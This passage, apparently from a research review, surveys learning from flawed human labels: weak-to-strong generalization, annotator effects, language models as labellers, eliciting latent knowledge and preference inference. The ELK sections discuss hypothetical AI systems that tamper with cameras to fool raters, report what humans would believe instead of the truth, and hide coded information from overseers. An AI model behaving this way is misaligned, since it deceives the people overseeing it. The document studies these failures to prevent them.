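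The chess models outplayed the people in their data only at a low sampling temperature. Compared with ordinary sampling, a low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, and by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious mistake, and that different players make different mistakes.

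A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles one rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1,500 does not resemble a noisier version of one rated 2,000. If so, players rated 1,500 share gaps in their understanding that a vote can't correct. In support, the researchers found that the moves of the higher-rated group varied less. This evidence is fairly weak, since good players would also vary less if they found the best move more often.

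But lowering the temperature makes a model repeat shared mistakes more often. A model trained on the texts about goldfish would assert the myth 82% of the time at an ordinary temperature, and almost every time at a temperature near zero.

### Strong students with weak supervisors

Many mistakes are neither random nor shared by everyone. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what happens when a capable model learns from a less capable one, as an analogy for people supervising models that know more than they do. (Burns had also led the work on contrast-consistent search.)

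They fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new examples, including some it got wrong. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels. To find out how well the larger model could do, they also fine-tuned a copy of it on correct labels. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

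If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of it.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
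| Chess puzzles | near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | usually about 10%, hardly ever above 20% |

Burns and colleagues suggest that the student already represents many of these tasks from pretraining, so the labels only have to indicate which task to do. They got better results on the language tasks by also rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when these contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. But the reward presumably helps only if the answers the student represents most readily are right. If those answers reflect popular belief instead, it could make the student ignore a correct label.

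The students also learned some of the supervisor's mistakes. In many cases they agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so they must have made some of the same errors. When the two models were far apart in size, the student's performance often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that moment required the correct labels. Burns and colleagues would expect a student fine-tuned in the ordinary way on unlimited data to imitate the supervisor perfectly.

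Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to do so. One possible reason is that a small model's mistakes are hard for a large model to represent. In a synthetic test, the researchers compared random errors with easily copied errors, which came from supervisors that used a subset of the student's features. Students tended to do better when the errors were harder to copy.

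This makes it risky to apply the results to human supervisors. A model predicts a great many human mistakes in pretraining, so it may represent them much better than it represents a small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues list this among the main differences between their experiments and the real problem. If they are right, human errors would be easier to learn, which would favour a model that reports what a person would conclude. The poor result on people's preferences between replies is also a bad sign for teaching human values this way, although it comes from one private dataset and older models.

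### Which mistakes does the student inherit?

Most later theories attribute the gains to something that stops the student from copying its supervisor. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a line of work in which the student improves because it can't fit the supervisor's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three other common assumptions: the student has more capacity, its training penalises complicated solutions more strongly (regularisation), or training stops early. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training the student for too long, and finds that the supervisor's quality limits what the student can achieve.

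Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out exactly which errors get through for a simple kind of student, one that keeps every pattern it can represent and discards the rest. Measured by average squared error,

student's error = supervisor's error − E + T

where E is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can't represent, and T is the part of the truth that it can't represent. A mistake that the student can represent therefore passes on in full.

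In one of their examples, u, v and z are independent features that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can represent u and z but not v, and the supervisor's labels are 2u + z + v. The example compares two possible truths:

| Truth | Supervisor's mistake | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 1.5u + z | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −u/2 − v | 2.5u + z + 2v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

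In the top row, the student reproduces the entire mistake and also loses v, which was correct. In the bottom row, dropping v removes more error than it adds. But the labels and the trained student are identical in both cases, so without correct labels nobody could tell whether the student is better or worse than its supervisor.

Li and Cai include a second supervisor, with labels −2u + z − v, but even unlimited unlabelled data from both doesn't help, because comparing supervisors shows how their errors differ but not what error they share. A limited number of correct labels can resolve this. The number needed to choose between supervisors depends on how many relevant directions remain uncertain, not on how many features the student has. The proofs cover students whose outputs change linearly with their training labels, so they apply only loosely to a fine-tuned language model.

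Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used real language models, training students of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from supervisors of 1 to 3 billion across 15 tasks. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5% with training, compared with 79.2% for their supervisors. On test questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time. It was right 42.2% of the time on questions that the supervisor got right but the student trained on correct labels got wrong. So the students ignored many of the supervisor's mistakes but also learned things that training on correct labels had not brought out.

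Students gained more when their errors initially differed from the supervisor's. The correlation between error similarity and the size of the gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models. Goel and colleagues did not vary similarity experimentally, so something else could explain part of the relationship.

### When the model learns the annotator

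A model can also score well by learning the habits of particular annotators. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. To build a dataset, researchers often show annotators one sentence and ask them to write a second for each label. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the second sentence alone, so it could not judge whether that sentence followed from the first. It still predicted the right label about 67% of the time on one large dataset and 53% on another, compared with about a third for guessing. Annotators tended, for example, to use words such as "nobody" when they wanted a contradiction.

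In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested whether models learn to recognise individual annotators. They used three datasets in which annotators had written most of the text and a small number of people had produced most of the examples. They fine-tuned a BERT model with and without a code identifying the annotator. They also tested the model on groups of five annotators whose work it hadn't seen, and compared its accuracy with that on a random sample of the same size.

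| Dataset | Accuracy without the code | Accuracy with the code | Largest drop for an unseen group |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 52.2% | 56.4% | 23 points |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 53.6% | 55.3% | 10 points |
| MNLI (inference between sentences) | 82.9% | 84.5% | 5 points |

Knowing who had written an example clearly helped the model on two of the three datasets, but the improvement on the third, CommonsenseQA, could be chance. The model could also often identify the writer from the text. Its scores for the five most productive annotators in CommonsenseQA ranged from 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

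The drop for unseen annotators was consistent only on OpenBookQA, where accuracy fell by at least 12 points for all five groups. On the other datasets, it fell for some groups and rose for others. New annotators might have written harder questions. To test this, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of a productive annotator's examples into the training set, keeping the set the same size. Accuracy on that annotator's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which suggests the model had needed to learn that person's way of writing, but it hardly changed on MNLI.

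These annotators also wrote the text, so the model partly learned an author variable. A random test set would hide the problem because it contains examples from the same people as the training set. Geva and colleagues recommend testing on examples from people who contributed nothing to the training data.

### Predicting each person's label

If annotators legitimately disagree, a developer may want a model to learn their differences. Deng and colleagues trained models to predict the label y that a particular annotator a would give to a text x, or P(y | x, a). They gave each annotator an embedding and a second one based on the average of that person's other labels.

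One sentence in their data describes readers who had faced discrimination because they were older. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), four annotators rated it −1, 0, −2 and −2. A model given only the text predicted −1 for everyone, while the model with embeddings predicted −1, 0, −1 and −2. Across the whole sentiment dataset, the embeddings raised BERT's accuracy from 47% to 65%. Larger versions of the same models did little better than smaller ones when given only the text, as one would expect if the missing information was about the annotator.

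The model had no such information about annotators who weren't in the training data. For them, the embeddings gave no improvement on any of the five datasets with many annotators, and on the sentiment data they lowered accuracy from 44% to 38%. Little of what the model had learned about the training annotators carried over to other people.

### Majority votes that match nobody's rule

Many datasets contain only the majority label, which can be inconsistent even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose three people agree that a comment is hate speech if, and only if, it is insulting and targets a protected group, but they interpret a particular comment differently:

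| | Insulting | Targets a group | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | yes | yes | yes |
| Annotator B | yes | no | no |
| Annotator C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority labels violate the rule even though each of the three annotators follows it, so a model trained on those labels would have to learn a pattern that no annotator follows.

Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues looked for signs of this in data about emotions and moral concerns (*Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, 2024). They gave six language models 45 labelled examples in the prompt and asked for more labels of the same kind. The example texts stayed the same, but their labels came either from one annotator or from the majority. The models usually predicted the majority's labels less well than those of most individuals. On average, the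 majority ranked at about the 22nd percentile.

The models' predictions also tended to match annotators who often disagreed with the majority, but few of these correlations were statistically significant, and the study covered only eleven annotators. Chochlakis and colleagues call their evidence correlational and conclude that majority voting explains only part of the models' poor performance on these tasks. Still, a low score against majority labels doesn't necessarily mean a model has failed to understand people.

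### Language models as annotators

Developers and researchers increasingly use language models to label data. They usually give the model a definition and assume the model will apply it. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) show why the definition matters with an example: "You are awful at this" might count as toxic in an online game but not as hate speech, because it doesn't target a protected group.

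The same researchers at the California Institute of Technology tested whether models follow the definition or their own idea of the concept, using nine models and five datasets of toxic or hateful text (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026, *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*). They first asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how close the explanation was to each dataset's official definition. Within a dataset, models with closer explanations labelled more accurately (a correlation of 0.41, based on these five datasets and a sixth), but having memorised the texts was not associated with higher accuracy.

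Better prompts helped only a little. The models' average accuracy was 80.3% with just the name of the task and 82.0% with the correct definition. Additional instructions or examples fixed only 34.8% of the original errors, and 20.8% of those made with over 90% stated confidence.

The researchers also gave the models definitions from other datasets:

| Definition in the prompt | Accuracy | Change in how much the models flagged | Average stated confidence |
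|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | 82.0% | reference | 88.1% |
| Hate speech, from Fox News comments | 82.6% | −7.2 points | 90.6% |
| Hate speech, from Twitter | 78.5% | −12.1 points | 88.1% |
| Toxicity in games | 76.4% | +13.1 points | 88.5% |

The models flagged less text with narrow definitions and more with broad ones, but their accuracy never fell far. Their existing concept of toxicity seems to have limited how much a definition could change what they flagged. Their confidence did not indicate whether the definition was the right one for the data.

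Oddly, a definition from another dataset did slightly better than the correct one. Casanova and colleagues suggest that this definition may have been closer to the models' own concept of toxicity, or that the dataset's labels may not match its official definition very well. If the labels don't match, the annotators had also relied on their own idea of toxicity. The study counts any disagreement with the annotators as an error, so some of the errors that the models failed to correct may not have been mistakes. The newest of the nine models dates from 2025, and current models may follow definitions more closely.

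A developer might hope to cancel out one model's idiosyncrasies by using several models, but this requires their errors to be independent. Goel and colleagues measured whether models make the same mistakes more often than their accuracy would imply:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two unrelated models that each answer 90% of yes/no questions correctly will agree on 82% of them by chance, 81% because both are right and 1% because both are wrong. If two models with the same accuracy agree on 91%, κ is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. Among 130 models, κ was higher for more capable models, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers.

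Models used as judges also give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark answers to difficult questions without an answer key, and the pattern held for all nine, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but 67% of those from a Llama model that had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test.

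Three capable models used as annotators would therefore supply the seven quantities that the Dawid-Skene method needs, but probably not the independence it also needs. If all three had learned the same idea of toxicity from similar text, the method could recover that idea and assign each model a high accuracy, even if the developer defined toxicity differently.

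## Reporting what is true or what a human would conclude

Even if annotators are careful, independent and right about everything they can see, a model may encode facts they can't see. When asked about those facts, the model could report them or report what a person would conclude from the visible evidence. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem of training a model to report facts it encodes but its trainers can't observe.

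### The diamond and the camera

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault by operating many machines in sequences too complicated for people to follow. Its core component, a *predictor*, receives the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system looks for actions whose video would get a good rating.

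Some actions keep the diamond safe, while others only make it look safe, for example by replacing it with a fake or tampering with the camera. Both kinds of action would get good ratings. Extra cameras would catch some of the tampering, but a more capable system might get around them too.

If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief swaps the real one for a fake, it presumably represents the swap internally. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can give reliable answers only in simple cases, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. Developers would train the reporter on those cases and hope that it also answers correctly when people can't tell.

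To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues imagine that a predictor and people both reason with Bayes nets (sets of variables with arrows showing which influence which), but use different variables. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while people have one for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "out of the country".

A *direct translator* starts from what the predictor has inferred about its own variables. It finds the points where the diamond is, checks which human description covers them, and answers accordingly. A *human simulator* uses only the footage, the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

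| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robbery fails | a diamond | yes | yes |
| A thief takes the diamond openly | an empty pedestal | no | no |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | a diamond | no | yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last case, where people can't supply reliable labels. If training produces the human simulator, the system will again favour plans that fool people.

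### Checking the premises

The argument assumes that the predictor has represented the tampering, which is plausible but not certain. The predictor has to process the swap well enough to predict that the picture won't change. But if the fake looks identical in every later frame, the real diamond's location has no effect on the video. Hong's result on predictive information implies that the predictor could then discard that location without making worse predictions, and if it did, even a perfect translator couldn't report it.

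Real networks also don't reason with a single tidy Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues agree, but *Eliciting latent knowledge* uses one as a test case because they think a method that works for messy networks should also work for a simple one. *Prizes for ELK proposals* mentions other test cases, such as a predictor that draws deductions from premises.

If people label every training case correctly, both reporters fit the labels equally well. This is the identifiability problem again, and better data can only partly solve it. Suppose the vault's camera has 100 software weaknesses that a person could think of. A human operator uses weakness 9 to tamper with the camera and then labels the result, while an observer checks only weaknesses 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that simulated the observer would get this case wrong, so the operator's label favours the direct translator.

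But a reporter could instead simulate an ideal observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would fit the operator's labels but miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. AI assistants could teach people some of that physics, but the predictor might still learn things that would take people much longer to discover.

### When people make mistakes

Human mistakes break the tie in favour of the human simulator, as long as they are predictable. Suppose each reporter gives a probability of 99% to the answer it favours. When a person makes a predictable mistake, the simulator gives the recorded label 99% and the translator gives it 1%, so the simulator gains

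log₂(0.99 / 0.01) ≈ 6.6 bits

With a million labels and one such mistake per thousand, the simulator's total advantage is about 6,600 bits. If training otherwise selected the reporter with the shorter description, it would produce the simulator unless the simulator's description was at least 6,600 bits (about 830 bytes) longer. With 10,000 labels and the same error rate, the advantage would be only 66 bits. Random mistakes give neither reporter an advantage on average.

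Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the problem. Developers could penalise an answer only when people are confident that it is wrong, train AI critics to point out possible mistakes, and recheck the labels with an unusually large effect on the reporter. They could also develop methods that need fewer labels, provided these don't favour the simulator.

They consider this less fundamental than the choice between two reporters that fit equally well. For current language models, however, it may be more urgent, because human labels contain many mistakes that a model has learned to predict in pretraining. Real training does not fit every mistake, though, as the experiments on weak-to-strong generalization showed.

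### Penalising complexity

Penalising complicated reporters can favour the direct translator, because it only has to map one set of variables onto another, whereas a simulator has to model how people reason. But the mapping can grow with the predictor's model of the world, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the penalty could eventually favour the simulator.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. The predictor tracks individual cells, while people see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 and think in terms of objects that move and collide. A reporter that translates from cells to objects must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its description grows in proportion to the number of cells. A reporter that simulates people's conclusions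 needs only the rules for how they expect the objects to behave. The description of those rules can grow more slowly, so the simulator is simpler when the objects are large enough.

Penalising computation has a similar weakness. The penalty is meant to favour the translator, which can reuse the predictor's results, over the simulator, which has to compute its own. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, reading the relevant ones may take longer than working out what a person would think. Christiano and colleagues are still more hopeful about penalising computation than about penalising complexity, because a well-chosen set of hard questions might make the simulator slower than the translator.

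Language models give another reason to doubt that simplicity will help. Pretraining already rewards the model for predicting what people say, so a reporter could reuse that ability and need to learn little more to simulate a human. Christiano and colleagues mention this kind of reuse but concentrate on reporters that do the simulation themselves, which they think are harder to rule out.

Consistency checks look somewhat more promising. Suppose a pattern of actions leads to successful tampering 49% of the time, and the vault independently protects the diamond 1% of the time. The diamond then looks safe in about half of cases. People don't know that the pattern matters and consider tampering and successful protection equally likely. A human simulator would therefore report each about 25% of the time, but both together only 0.5%. If the two were independent, it would report both about 6% of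 the time. A direct translator would report 49%, 1% and 0.5%, which fits independence.

Developers could penalise such unexplained correlations. A simulator might learn to find the suspicious ones and adjust its answers to hide them, but Christiano and colleagues say their argument for this is far from conclusive.

### Rewarding answers that depend on the predictor's state

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues had developed the problem, offered prizes for solutions. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Its *ELK prize results* groups most of the proposals by the counterexamples that defeat them.

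One group starts from two situations that have the same predicted video, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, while a direct translator can tell them apart. Developers could therefore reward reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state.

But a reporter can use that state as a source of random numbers. Suppose a person who saw the video would put the chance of theft at 2%. The reporter could turn the predictor's activations into an arbitrary number between 0 and 1 and report a theft whenever the number was below 0.02. Its answers would depend on the predictor's state but would be unrelated to whether a theft had occurred.

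Some proposals therefore required the answers to help another AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. Random-looking answers are hard to use for this, but the reporter could agree on a code with the other AI. It could hide information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Developers could restrict the wording and demand consistent answers, but the Alignment Research Center can still imagine a reporter encoding information in the details of an invented but plausible story, though it grants that this may not be practical.

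It gave prizes to proposals that were hard to defeat in this way, even if they didn't solve the problem. A counterexample shows that a reward doesn't guarantee honest reporting, but an ordinary network might not find the code, which could be difficult to learn.

### Making the teacher's answers true

A reporter can also give answers that are true only because it uses words in the wrong sense. Whether a sentence is true depends on what its words refer to, and training on a teacher's answers rewards any way of matching words to the predictor's internal features that makes those answers true. "The diamond is in the room" could refer to an unrelated feature that happened to be active in exactly the training cases where the teacher said the diamond was there.

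An unrelated feature that is active half the time has a one in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of matching 20 yes/no answers. Among a billion such features, about 950 would match by chance. With 40 answers, the expected number of matches falls to 0.0009, so more data quickly eliminates coincidences. But it wouldn't eliminate a reporter that first predicted what the teacher would say and then selected a meaning that made that answer true, and such a reporter would have all the faults of a human simulator.

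The objection shows that "train it to tell the truth" is an incomplete goal, because the reporter must also use words in the intended sense every time. A possible remedy is to train the reporter on explanations by interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a network do. This would make the reporter more likely to use the predictor's structure, but the reporter could also copy the researchers' mistakes.

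Some human concepts have no exact counterpart in the predictor. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that attributes flu to viruses, questioned by people who blame bad air, or miasma. They think that if ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should say miasma was present, since people use the word for whatever causes such outbreaks, but not if someone poisoned the guests. A successful direct translator might therefore leave people's mistaken theory of disease uncorrected. Christiano and colleagues consider miasma too vague a concept for a clear test, and limit their project to straightforward questions, such as whether a diamond is in a room.

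### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created an experimental version of the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models. They trained each one to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 41 = 74.

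They then fitted linear probes to the activations on Alice's questions, with correct answers as labels. A probe that reads the correct answer and one that reads the model's upcoming output would fit these labels equally well. The two give different results on Bob's questions.

In the hardest test, they fitted the probes only to the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. As in the weak-to-strong experiments, they scored each probe by the share of a performance gap it recovered, but they measured performance by AUROC. The bottom of the gap is the score of a probe fitted to Bob's wrong answers, and the top is the score of one fitted to correct answers on Alice's questions. The bottom averaged 0.53, the top 0.87 and the best probe 0.79, so the best probe recovered about three quarters of the gap.

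| Method | Fitted to | Tested on | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best labelled probe | Alice's questions | Bob's questions | 89% |
| Best labelled probe | Alice's easy questions | Bob's hard questions | 75% |
| Contrast-consistent search | Alice's easy questions | Bob's hard questions | 54% |
| Contrast-consistent search | all questions | Bob's hard questions | 15% |

Probes on middle layers usually kept giving the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as the best probe on the kind of data they were trained on. They could choose this layer without knowing the answers to Bob's questions.

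The wording of the prompts also mattered. For Mistral 7B, mixing ten or more templates lowered the average share recovered from 63% to 41%. Contrast-consistent search fell from 67% to about zero, while the best labelled probe fell only from 87% to 83%.

They also built a detector that learned what the activations normally look like on Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. It did less well on datasets where the model had barely learned Bob's mistakes, so it was probably detecting more than his name.

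This is good evidence that a model can keep representing a correct answer while giving a wrong one, and that a probe can find it. But the experiment is easier than the diamond problem, because Bob makes mistakes on easy questions as well as hard ones, and correct labels on Alice's questions already rule out his method of answering. The labels never fit both the truth and the judgement of a person who is wrong about hard cases. The experiment therefore tests whether a probe follows the truth or the model's output, but not whether it follows the truth or a well-informed human's opinion.

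An author variable also fits the results. Alice is always right, so what Alice would say always matches what is true. Joshi and colleagues' small networks computed the answers of both truthful and untruthful agents regardless of who was speaking, and quirky models may do the same. In four of the datasets, the prompt asks what the character thinks, such as whether Bob thinks a city is in the Northern hemisphere, so a model that gives Bob's mistaken view is answering the question correctly.

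Later work has run related tests. *MechELK* (2026) uses quirky versions of newer models, including Llama-3, but describes its benchmark as 1,200 factual questions, so it doesn't directly replicate the experiments on the 12 datasets. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside a model to reveal what the model knows. Because this persona also learns from training examples, it could still learn to report what people would conclude.

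Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word both from the model's outputs and from its internals. This shows that researchers can uncover information a model was trained not to state, but in this case they already knew the word and could check their answer.

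### From the worst case to ordinary training

Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, because a method that works on current models might fail suddenly on more capable ones. Their counterexamples therefore don't show how often training would produce a human simulator. They think it is unclear which reporter ordinary training would produce, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. In practice, they would train many different reporters and treat any report of tampering as a warning, because there is no reason for a human simulator to report tampering that a person wouldn't.

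Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the argument into theorems. They call an answer y to a question about Y honest if, for every alternative ŷ,

P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | observations)

where the probabilities come from the model's own picture of the world. An honest answer can therefore be false. A football referee who trusts a linesman's report is honest even when the linesman has made a mistake.

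They prove that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every "robustly capable" model simulates the evaluator. This follows largely from the definition, since a robustly capable model earns the highest possible reward in every situation, and the evaluator's opinion determines the reward. Real models don't always earn the highest possible reward, so they may not copy every mistake.

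Another theorem covers an evaluator who is always right during training but would be wrong elsewhere. If training has no bias toward any capable model over another, it may produce a simulator. Actual training does have such biases, because networks learn some solutions more easily than others. So the theorem shows that correct feedback alone doesn't guarantee an honest model, though training may still usually produce one. The theorem also assumes that people and the model share variables, so it doesn't address the translation problem that Christiano and colleagues focus on.

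In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried a practical remedy. They told a model during training how reliable its evaluator was, and at test time that the evaluator was ideal. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. It earned a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer and a reward of s for agreeing with it, where s measured the evaluator's suggestibility. During training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt described its value. At test time, the prompt described an evaluator who was not suggestible.

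On average, the model agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after training without the descriptions. With randomly shuffled descriptions the average was 47.6%, so extra text in the prompt doesn't explain the improvement. But three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the model's original tendency to agree.

In another experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B only on politically slanted articles, with labels for the slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. It gave even-handed responses 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% when trained without labels, but the original model had scored 82.0% before this training. The judge was an AI model from the same family as the one that wrote the training articles, which may have affected the scores.

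The prize results had discussed a similar idea, in which developers label data from a series of increasingly careful evaluators and ask the model to extrapolate. The objection was that a model might learn only how each label relates to the data, and then behave unpredictably for a label that never occurred. The addition experiment doesn't fully answer this. Whenever s was below 1, correcting the user got a higher reward than agreeing, so training rewarded the model for being honest with less suggestible evaluators. A harder test would keep s above 1 throughout training, so that agreeing with a wrong answer always got a higher reward, and see whether the model corrected the user when told that the evaluator could not be swayed.

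## Inferring values from human choices

If an evaluator believes that a stolen diamond is still in the vault, someone could in principle open the vault and discover the error, but no one can check values this way. When a developer wants a model to learn how much people care about privacy, the target is a variable of the people who supply the data. Their choices depend on their values but also on their habits, false beliefs and impatience, and a choice alone is not enough to tell which part of it came from a value.

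### The same behaviour from opposite values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into two parts. A *reward function* R gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person values it. A *planner* p turns the reward function into a *policy* π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. An observer sees only the policy and has to find a pair that satisfies

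p(R) = π

Suppose someone always orders tea and never coffee. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | 1 | −1 | tea |
| Picks the worst option | −1 | 1 | tea |
| Orders tea whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | tea |

Watching this person in more cafés doesn't help, because the three pairs make the same prediction in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even if the observer knows the entire policy, every possible reward function fits it when paired with some planner. An assistant that acted on the wrong reward function could do a lot of damage. Whatever it does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

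Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't reliably rule out the third kind of pair, "do π whatever the rewards", because this empty explanation is about as short as any explanation can be. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x. Applying p to R gives the policy π, so K(π) can't be much larger than K(p, R) for any pair that explains the policy. Turning π into the third kind of pair takes only a few extra characters.

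Simplicity doesn't rule out the reversed pair either. If −p is the planner that does with R what p would do with −R, then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Two minus signs are enough to reverse the values a program attributes to someone, and they add almost nothing to the program's length. Armstrong and Mindermann show that also counting the program's running time doesn't solve the problem.

They also argue that the pair we would endorse is longer than the empty ones, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include facts like this. The claim that the endorsed pair is longer is a conjecture, and the results about length hold only for programming languages that can express operations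 such as negation briefly.

I think the reversed pair is the easier problem. The Dawid-Skene method can't tell "yes" from "no" until someone assumes that annotators do better than chance. Similarly, we can rule out the reversed pair by assuming that people usually get more of what they value than they would by acting at random. But this doesn't determine how much of a smoker's behaviour is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because no amount of observation can establish them. People must share many of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

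Looking at a person's internal reasoning might help an observer infer what they value. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she decides to stay in. She may want his money and think she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better cards. The two rewards are exact opposites, but an observer who could follow her reasoning could tell which is right. The observer would first have to know which part of her brain represents the odds and which represents Bob's mood, and the same difficulty arises in finding out what a probe measures.

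### Errors with a known structure

Two years earlier, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, had shown how much a few assumptions about human error can achieve. Methods for inferring preferences usually assume that people choose the best option apart from random noise. Someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit then appears to value smoking. Evans and colleagues instead put two specific kinds of error into the model: false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d days away counts for only

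1 / (1 + kd)

of its full value. With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum, and changes their mind when the day comes.

In their test case, a person is walking to a vegetarian café for lunch, and one route passes a doughnut shop. Someone who doesn't foresee the temptation takes that route and ends up with doughnuts, while someone who does takes a longer one. Neither path makes much sense for a person who prefers doughnuts, since a closer branch of the shop was available. The mistake, or the effort to avoid it, is therefore evidence about what the person wants.

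Evans and colleagues used Bayes' rule to infer a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. In one example, the person had doughnuts for lunch twice and took the long route to the café once. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A model without the bias inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the detour as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three lunches, 54% thought the person preferred the café. This is weak evidence that people reason as the model does, because 54% is close to an even split as well as to the model's figure.

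This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because Evans and colleagues supplied the list of possible errors and decided that the preference without discounting was the real one. Someone else could say that the person really wants doughnuts and takes the detour out of misplaced guilt. Still, the method shows that nobody has to specify the whole planner in advance, and that errors with a known pattern can reveal more than random ones.

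People's errors also change as they gain experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer the reward of someone who is still learning to pursue it. They prove that some methods work if the person improves in particular ways, and that no such guarantee is possible in other settings.

### What a reward model fits when annotators disagree

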